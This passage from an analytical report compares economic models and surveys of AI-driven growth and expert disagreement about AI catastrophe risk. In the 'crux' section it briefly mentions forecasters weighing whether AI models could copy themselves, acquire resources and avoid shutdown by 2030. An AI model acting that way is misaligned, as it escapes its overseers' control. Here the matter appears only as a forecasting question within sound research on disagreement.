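All seven inputs change from one scenario to the next, so better AI alone does not explain the gap between 2.4 and 15.4 percent growth. Someone who finds 15 percent implausible could doubt either the assumed AI capabilities or how widely people would use AI by 2030.

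Even the capability input partly measures adoption. Its starting value, 14 percent of work in mid-2026, comes from the tasks for which people already use Anthropic's Claude at work. A task that AI could do but that hardly anyone gives it counts as zero, so the starting value probably understates what AI can do.

### Holding AI fixed

In one run, Korinek and colleagues kept the substantial scenario's assumptions about capability, adoption and productivity gain. They took the replacement of workers, difficult job search and lack of new tasks from the extreme scenario, and also made it hard for the economy to add machines and other capital.

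GDP in 2030 is then 7.2 percent higher than it would be without AI, instead of 8.3 percent higher. But workers' total income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP instead of rising by about 0.8 percent. Two economists who disagreed about these inputs could publish similar growth forecasts and still disagree about whether AI makes workers richer or poorer.

Another set of runs changes only how quickly pay in cognitive jobs adjusts when demand for those workers falls. These are the results for the extreme scenario in 2030:

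| How quickly pay adjusts | GDP, compared with no AI | Cognitive workers' pay, compared with no AI | Cognitive workers' unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | +36.6% | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap closes in a year | +32.4% | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Half the gap closes in seven years | +29.2% | +2.8% | 24.0% |

AI is identical in all three rows. If pay falls at once, firms keep most of their cognitive workers at much lower wages. If it falls slowly, those who keep their jobs lose little or nothing, but many others are out of work. Evidence about how pay changed after earlier economic shocks might help to choose between these rows, but better tests of AI systems would not.

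The 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh allows the reverse exercise, changing the assumptions about AI while keeping the economics the same. It ranks tasks by complexity, and machines take over more complex tasks as technology improves. The main scenarios differ in how quickly this happens and whether machines ever take over the most complex tasks. If investment in machines keeps up with automation, wages can rise along with output. If automation outpaces investment, displaced workers move into the remaining tasks and wages fall, even while the economy grows rapidly.

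### Effects that do not add up

Korinek and colleagues' published runs never change capability alone, but a reader can calculate its effect on TFP. Their approximate formula closely resembles Acemoglu's:

TFP gain = labor's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work on which people use AI × productivity gain

Labor's share of income is 0.6. The formula measures the productivity gain in logarithms, so the modest scenario's 35 percent becomes 0.30. The table starts from the modest scenario and substitutes the extreme scenario's values for capability and adoption. The last column spreads the gain over the six years from 2024 to the start of 2030.

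| Change to the modest scenario | Calculation | TFP gain by 2030 | Added to yearly TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 | 0.72% | 0.12 points |
| Capability only | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.30 | 1.80% | 0.30 points |
| Adoption only | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.30 | 2.16% | 0.36 points |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.30 | 5.40% | 0.90 points |

Changing only the capability assumption adds 0.18 points to yearly growth, and changing only the adoption assumption adds 0.24, for a total of 0.42. Changing both adds 0.78. The extra 0.36, nearly half of the combined effect, arises because wider use adds more to growth when AI can do more. Averaging over the two orders in which the assumptions can be changed, as in the dispute between D and E, attributes 46 percent of the increase to capability and 54 percent to adoption.

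The published runs show the same pattern for GDP. Korinek and colleagues ran two scenarios under different assumptions about the supply of capital. In one case it is hard to add machines and data centers, and in the other the economy can add any amount without paying investors a higher return. The table shows how far GDP in 2030 is above its level without AI, followed by how much this adds to average yearly growth from 2024.

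| | Capital is hard to add | Capital is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial scenario | 6.4% (1.0 points a year) | 10.0% (1.6 points a year) |
| Extreme scenario | 21.3% (3.2 points a year) | 43.3% (6.0 points a year) |

Starting from the top left, unlimited capital alone adds 0.6 points to yearly growth, and the extreme scenario alone adds 2.2. Together they add 5.0 points, far more than the sum of 2.8. The extreme scenario moves much more work from people to machines, so a shortage of machines reduces growth more. Switching scenarios changes adoption and job search as well as capability, so the 2.2 points are not the effect of capability alone.

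Someone who ran only the first mixed case might conclude that the supply of capital hardly matters, which is right for the substantial scenario but badly wrong for the extreme one. Publishing all four runs avoids this mistake and takes almost no extra work once the model exists.

### Asking the public for inputs

Korinek and colleagues also used their model to work out what members of the public believe about AI's economic effects without asking them to forecast growth. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They answered five questions, and the researchers converted each answer into a setting:

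- **Capability:** by when AI will do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery
- **Adoption:** how much of the work AI can do people will regularly use it for in 2030
- **Replacement:** whether AI will do five of the tasks alone or with a worker
- **Productivity:** how long a suitable task takes with AI compared with doing it without AI
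- **Job search:** how long someone who loses a job to AI will need to find one in a new occupation

The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030. The researchers assumed that all eight tasks together represent 95 percent of cognitive work, so six represent 71 percent. Cognitive work is 62 percent of all work, which gives a capability setting of 44 percent, between the substantial and extreme scenarios. The median for adoption was 40 percent, the same as in the substantial scenario, and the median for replacement was 47 percent, slightly below the value in the modest scenario.

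The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. The median result was 5.3 percent annual growth, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. But the median answers combine more capable AI and less replacement of workers than that scenario assumes, so, as with A and B, similar growth rates can come from different beliefs.

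The public's answers also vary most on the productivity gain. Its upper quartile is about eleven times its lower quartile, compared with about three times for both capability and adoption. Ratios are a sensible comparison because the formula for TFP multiplies its inputs. Around 30 percent of respondents thought AI saved no time at all on a task suited to it, while 49 percent thought it cut the time at least in half. Part of this spread may not be disagreement, since people in different jobs can truthfully report different savings.

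The conversion from answers to settings has two weaknesses. The productivity question was about today's AI, but the researchers used the answers for 2030, which leaves out any improvement in the meantime. The capability setting also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When people in cognitive jobs estimated how much of their own working time would go to tasks AI could do about as well by 2030, their median answer was 27 percent, compared with 71 percent from the list of tasks. Using 27 percent would put the capability setting at about 17 percent of all work, below even the modest scenario.

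### Disagreements that have no setting

The main strength of this method is that the model requires a number for every setting. A forecaster can write that adoption will be slow without saying how slow, but someone using Anthropic's model has to choose a figure, such as 20 or 40 percent, and can then compare it with data as they arrive.

Changing one assumption at a time works only for disagreements that the model's designers anticipated. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of all work in 2030 and growth is 5.4 percent, while in GATE growth may exceed 20 percent when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. The elasticity of substitution is similar in both models, so it explains little of the difference in growth.

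Adoption explains part of the difference, because people in the substantial scenario use AI on only 40 percent of the work it can affect, while GATE has no delay between capability and use. Much of the rest probably comes from how the models are built. In GATE, investors can keep adding digital workers by building more computing capacity. Anthropic's model treats computing power like any other capital and fixes how strongly its supply responds to higher returns. GATE also covers the whole world rather than the United States, and the two models define tasks somewhat differently. Changing just one setting in either model would not make their results match.

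A missing setting can also make a disagreement about economic effects look like one about capabilities. GATE has no setting for slow adoption, the surveyed economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth. An economist could approximate slow adoption by raising the amount of computing power needed for automation. The growth path might then match the economist's forecast, but anyone who compared the settings would conclude that the economist doubted AI's capabilities.

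Neither model can settle the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu about faster research. Epoch AI left out AI's effect on research in other fields, partly because including it can make growth accelerate without limit, which the model cannot handle. Korinek and colleagues include research, but in their extreme scenario AI adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. They consider this a lower bound because better research in their model does not lead to better AI.

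The models also make opposite assumptions about physical work. Anthropic's model includes no advances in robotics, while GATE, as Epoch AI acknowledges, assumes that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots.

Modelers can add the missing mechanisms, but Potlogea and Ho warn that adding more and more obstacles risks forcing a model to produce the result its builders wanted, so they made the obstacles in their model optional. Their concern is fair, but leaving obstacles out by default also affects the result. A good test is to run both models with the same two sets of beliefs. If capability accounts for most of the gap in one model and little of it in the other, the answer depends on the choice of model, and the two sides should debate that choice first.

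### Defaults are not forecasts

Every model needs starting numbers, and readers easily mistake the results for a prediction. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* introduced GATE's results as bold claims, with the 23 percent growth in 2027 as the main example. Potlogea and Ho themselves call that outcome extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's guide to GATE describes the model's results as conditional forecasts that do not represent the organisation's views, and recommends using the model to study general patterns rather than to get precise numbers.

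Ege Erdil, who started the project, forecasts slower growth than GATE does. His median date for growth above even 5 percent is decades away, so anyone who took GATE's default for his opinion would exaggerate his disagreement with economists.

Some of GATE's results may also be calculation errors. The program searches for the best investment plan by trial and improvement. Epoch AI warns that this search can fail for some settings and suggests changing them slightly to see whether the result changes sharply. This check is particularly important when changing one assumption at a time, because a failed search could look like a large effect of that assumption.

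Korinek and colleagues publish three scenarios rather than a single default, without assigning them probabilities. Their model can therefore show what would follow from a set of beliefs, but a finance ministry wanting an overall growth forecast would still have to decide how likely each scenario is.

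## Testing whether the separation brings forecasters closer together

Surveys and models can show where two people disagree, but there is little evidence on whether doing so changes anyone's forecast. The most detailed study was about a different subject, the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Repeated surveys and a public exchange between two rival camps provide a little more evidence.

### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

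*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

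The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarize the other's views. The skeptics also read essays arguing for concern and could question AI risk specialists in three group sessions.

| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
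|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But the discussions may not have caused this. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave this attention as the reason. They could have learned about it from the news, and the project had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part.

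Academics who have worked with their opponents report mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The academics rarely gave up their original theory, but often developed a more nuanced view of the problem.

### Scoring a crux

The catastrophe project's main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned 33 of them into questions that each person answered in about ten minutes. They developed the most promising into four longer questions, which took about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then used the weighted average to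 calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

They then gave each question two scores. Its *value of information* is how much a person should expect their own forecast to change when they learn the answer. Its *value of discrimination* is how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be after both learn the answer.

Forecasters A, B and C can illustrate both. Suppose the question is whether rapid AI progress happens. C now forecasts 7 percent growth and would change this to 12 percent if the answer were yes or 2 percent if it were no. A now forecasts 3 percent and would change this to 4 or 2 percent. The question therefore has more value of information for C, whose forecast would move 5 points rather than 1.

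To score a pair, the researchers need a single probability of the event, so they take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. B puts the odds of rapid progress at 1 to 9 and C puts them at 1 to 1, so their combined odds are 1 to 3, or a probability of 25 percent.

| Pair | Gap now | Gap with rapid progress | Gap without it | Combined probability of rapid progress | Expected gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
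| B and C | 4 points | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| A and C | 4 points | 8 points | 0 | 50% | 4 points |
| A and B | 0 | 8 points | 0 | 25% | 2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues would call the question a *convergent crux* for B and C, whose expected gap shrinks, a *divergent crux* for A and B, whose expected gap grows, and neither for A and C.

The catastrophe project scored probabilities rather than growth rates, and many of the skeptics' probabilities were tiny. The researchers thought that a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often means more than one from 15 to 18 percent, so they used logarithms. If someone's probability changes from *p* to *q*, the size of the change is:

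q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

In one of their examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her probability of catastrophe will rise to 28 percent, and otherwise it will fall to 15.7 percent. With logarithms to base 10, the formula gives 0.00797 for the rise and 0.00267 for the fall:

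value of information = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

A perfect question, whose answer would let Alice know for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, would score 0.217. Her question scores about 2 percent of that, similar to the concerned group's best questions.

Many questions scored zero. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a skeptic with the alias Eve gave a 15 percent chance to a set of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks. Eve's probability of catastrophe was 3 percent and would stay there if the attacks happened, so learning the answer would not change that forecast.

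### The 5 percent crux

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting its short and long versions together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair who had the median score, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

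| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The combined probability that evaluators find the abilities is 22.2 percent. The researchers report that the pair should expect their gap to fall from 22.7 points to 21.48 once the answer is known, a drop of 1.2 points or about 5 percent. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, a drop of 1.0. The results apparently differ because the researchers measured the 5 percent in logarithms and then applied it to the 22.7 points.

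The expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake and Yael giving the test result different probabilities. If Yael's probability of 31.5 percent is right, Yael's forecast won't change on average, because coherent forecasters can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. But the combined probability is 9.3 points lower than Yael's, and Yael's forecast would differ by 11.1 points depending on the result. Under the combined probability, Yael's forecast should therefore fall by an average of 0.093 × 11.1, or 1.0 point.

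Blake and Yael therefore disagree about near-term capability, but that disagreement explains only about a twentieth of the gap. The rest could be about what such systems would do or what AI will be able to do after 2030. The most likely outcome is that evaluators don't find the abilities, and Yael becomes somewhat less worried while Blake's view hardly changes.

Answering some questions would move forecasters further apart. One was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their probability of catastrophe had halved. Riley, a concerned participant, gave catastrophe a 30 percent chance and would lower this to 15 percent if the researchers changed their minds, but raise it to 33.8 percent if they did not. Claire, a skeptic, gave catastrophe almost no chance and would not change her forecast either way. Since both thought the researchers were unlikely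 to change their minds, they should think it likely that their 30-point gap would grow to about 33 points.

The skeptics' most informative question was also about people they trusted, namely whether superforecasters would become much more worried. Neither group would learn much if the other changed its mind. Similarly, an economist might take notice if other economists began to forecast 10 percent growth, but not if AI researchers did.

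Better questions might narrow the gap more. Participants were never asked how they would react to several surprising events together, such as evaluators finding dangerous abilities in a year when AI also began to improve its own software. Careful interviews can also produce better cruxes. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that these questions were more informative than ones taken from forecasting platforms. Scores may still be modest because, as the institute notes in its summary of the collaboration, if one question could settle most of a large dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

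### What the two sides learned about each other

The project did better at clarifying the dispute. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups wrote that the skeptics' case rests on the many things that would all have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the lack of real-world evidence for theories of AI risk. They wrote that the concerned group's case rests on the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and commercial pressure to be careless.

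The two groups differed notably on one argument for concern, that people should be careful about terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. The skeptics thought this argument was strong, but the concerned group made much less of it, presumably because they did not think the outcome was unlikely.

Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other side, but some people still complained that their opponents misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that understanding an argument more deeply may take more than being able to summarize it. A stricter test would have asked Blake to predict Yael's numbers.

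The groups also found unexpected agreement once the researchers asked about more than catastrophe by 2100:

| | Skeptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life much worse within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| People develop powerful AI but do not deploy it widely by 2100 | 20.4% | 4% |
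| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The skeptics expected AI to become powerful, but they also expected a long delay between AI that outperforms people at almost all cognitive work and AI that runs the world. Their reasons included a long tail of tasks that still need humans, slow progress in robotics, and the time people take to adopt new technology. Economists give several of the same reasons for expecting moderate growth.

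Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the disagreement has little to do with AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new, and pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both sides said extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

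### What carries over to economic growth

The 5 percent figure is about catastrophe and is not a usable estimate of how much a crux would narrow a dispute about growth. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and the skeptics' probabilities were so close to zero that most answers could hardly change them. The cruxes also resolve 70 years before the outcome, whereas a forecast of growth to 2030 can be checked against new data every quarter.

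One of the project's two questions about growth asked whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43 percent among concerned participants and 2 percent among skeptics, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Yet the two groups gave almost the same probability to very capable AI by 2100. That looks like mechanism disagreement, although the two questions have different end dates, and the skeptics may have expected such AI to arrive mostly after 2070.

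Agreeing about growth would not have settled the dispute about catastrophe. Ten participants thought growth above 15 percent would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI that useful must be controllable, and others that it must be powerful enough to be dangerous. The other growth question was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030, and the answer had no value of information for the median person in either group.

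Two of the project's problems are likely to affect conditional forecasts of growth as well. The first is that quick answers can be unreliable. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes imagining that AI had caused two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030, but 17 percent when they spent an hour on a similar question. The same event made them more worried in the short exercise and less worried in the long one, though individual answers varied enormously.

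The other problem is that people may not react to events as they predict. Many concerned participants said new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but a few then lowered their forecasts considerably because governments had begun to take AI risk seriously. An economist who says today that rapid AI progress would bring 3.3 percent growth might likewise forecast a very different number after seeing that progress happen.

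### Asking a panel again and again

A repeated survey can check whether people change their forecasts as AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to run for three years, with new questions every month for AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its first round was in summer 2025.

In February 2026 the median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, double the figure in the survey by Karger and colleagues, but expected similar growth from it. Since the economists expected rapid progress to add only about 1 point of growth, doubling its probability should have very little effect on the overall forecast:

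(0.20 − 0.10) × 1 point = 0.1 points

This suggests that economists can disagree a lot about capability without disagreeing much about its effects. But the two samples contain different people, recruited in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show how an economist's growth forecast changes when they raise their probability of rapid progress.

For that, the same people have to answer the same question twice. LEAP did this in April and May 2026 with a question from its first round, about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. Respondents gave probabilities for ten levels of importance, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

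| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Following the same news therefore seems to have brought superforecasters closer to experts, but it did not do the same for the public. About three quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent rose by more than one level and 11 percent fell by more than one.

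A rating of AI's overall impact combines a forecast of its capabilities with a forecast of their effects, so we can't tell from these numbers which of the two people had changed their minds about. In the same round, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, yet superforecasters rated AI's impact slightly lower. They may expect a given level of AI to have less impact than the experts do.

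Later LEAP rounds have no published results for February's question about US growth. The closest question, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked in June and July 2026, covered growth in all advanced economies. Under rapid progress, the median expert expected 5 percent growth in 2050 and gave a 10 percent chance to growth of at least 10 percent. LEAP's economists had forecast 4.0 percent in February, but the June group also included AI scientists and people from industry. The AI experts in the original survey had already forecast 5.3 percent for the United States, with a median 90th percentile of 9.3 percent. These results don't suggest that growth forecasts jumped during a year when AI improved quickly, though the differences in region and respondents could hide a modest change.

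Even an exact repeat of the survey might show almost nothing if it covered only overall growth. If the LEAP economists doubled their probability of rapid progress again, their overall forecasts should rise by 0.2 percentage points, which is hard to detect when many people round to the nearest half a percent. The conditional forecasts are more informative. If they stayed at about 3 percent while the probability of rapid progress rose, economists would have changed their minds about AI progress but not about its effect on the economy.

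### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two of the best-known accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI that automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt technology slowly.

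Later that year, authors from both sides wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. They expected AI to behave like a normal technology until what they called strong AGI exists, and thought it would be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks but might still fail at everyday tasks. Most usefully, they agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it in the near future, though they still disagreed about how likely that was.

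This is a conditional forecast stated in words, and it seems to support Cunningham's view that the main dispute is about the technology. Two camps that seemed to have opposite theories of the economy expected similar results from the same AI. The exchange clarified the dispute, but it is hard to tell whether the two sides moved closer together, because the authors did not publish probabilities from before and after.

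The word "deployed" also matters because it takes deployment as given, and slow deployment is a large part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. The two sides could accept the joint statement and still disagree about what would happen if a company finished building strong AGI tomorrow. One might expect it to spread through the economy within months, while the other might expect hospitals, courts and factories to take decades to adopt it. To find out whether they disagree, they would need to answer a second question that specifies only what the AI can do.

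### The missing experiment

None of these projects compared people who separated the two questions with similar people who did not. The catastrophe project had no comparison group, LEAP's respondents all answer much the same questions, and the *Asterisk* authors volunteered to look for common ground. A randomized experiment could make this comparison at moderate cost.

Researchers would recruit people with different growth forecasts, put them in pairs, and assign each pair at random to one of three groups:

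- **Ordinary discussion:** The partners exchange their overall growth forecasts and try to explain the difference.
- **Separated discussion:** They exchange scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts, and discuss each in turn.
- **No discussion:** They only read the same background material and forecast again later.

The first two groups should talk for the same amount of time. The third group would show how much the news changes forecasts, which the catastrophe project could not measure.

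To measure narrowing, the researchers would compare the gap between each pair's overall forecasts before and after. They should also record the gaps in probabilities and conditional forecasts, but only at the end, because asking everyone for those numbers at the start would make the ordinary group separate the questions too.

Clarification needs a different test, in which partners predict each other's answers. Suppose A knows that C forecasts 7 percent growth, and assumes that C must be almost certain of rapid AI progress. A might guess that C gives rapid progress a 90 percent chance and expects 7.6 percent growth if it happens, which also yields a 7 percent forecast. C actually gives it a 50 percent chance and expects 12 percent growth if it happens. A would be wrong about both parts of C's forecast despite knowing the total, and would probably waste the conversation arguing about AI timelines.

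After a separated discussion, A could predict C's answers just by remembering C's numbers. Partners should therefore also predict answers they have not discussed, such as C's growth forecast if AI progress is rapid but electricity is scarce, or C's forecast for labor force participation. The correct answer is whatever the partner wrote down, so researchers could pay for accuracy on the same day, which they could not do with forecasts for 2050.

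The experiment would need more people than the 22 in the catastrophe project. Suppose the change in a pair's gap has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and separated discussion narrows the gap by 1 point more than ordinary discussion. Researchers would then need about 63 pairs in each group, or 378 people in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

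Researchers should report results separately for each kind of pair. Separation might bring B and C's forecasts closer together, while A and C might only get better at predicting each other. A and B have no gap to narrow, so an average over all pairs would hide what they learned.

The pairs could also help test whether people update as they say they will. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey in which eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters predicted AI's effects on society under several hypothetical test results. Researchers could ask the pairs similar questions, wait six months for real results, and check whether people's new forecasts match the ones they said they would make.
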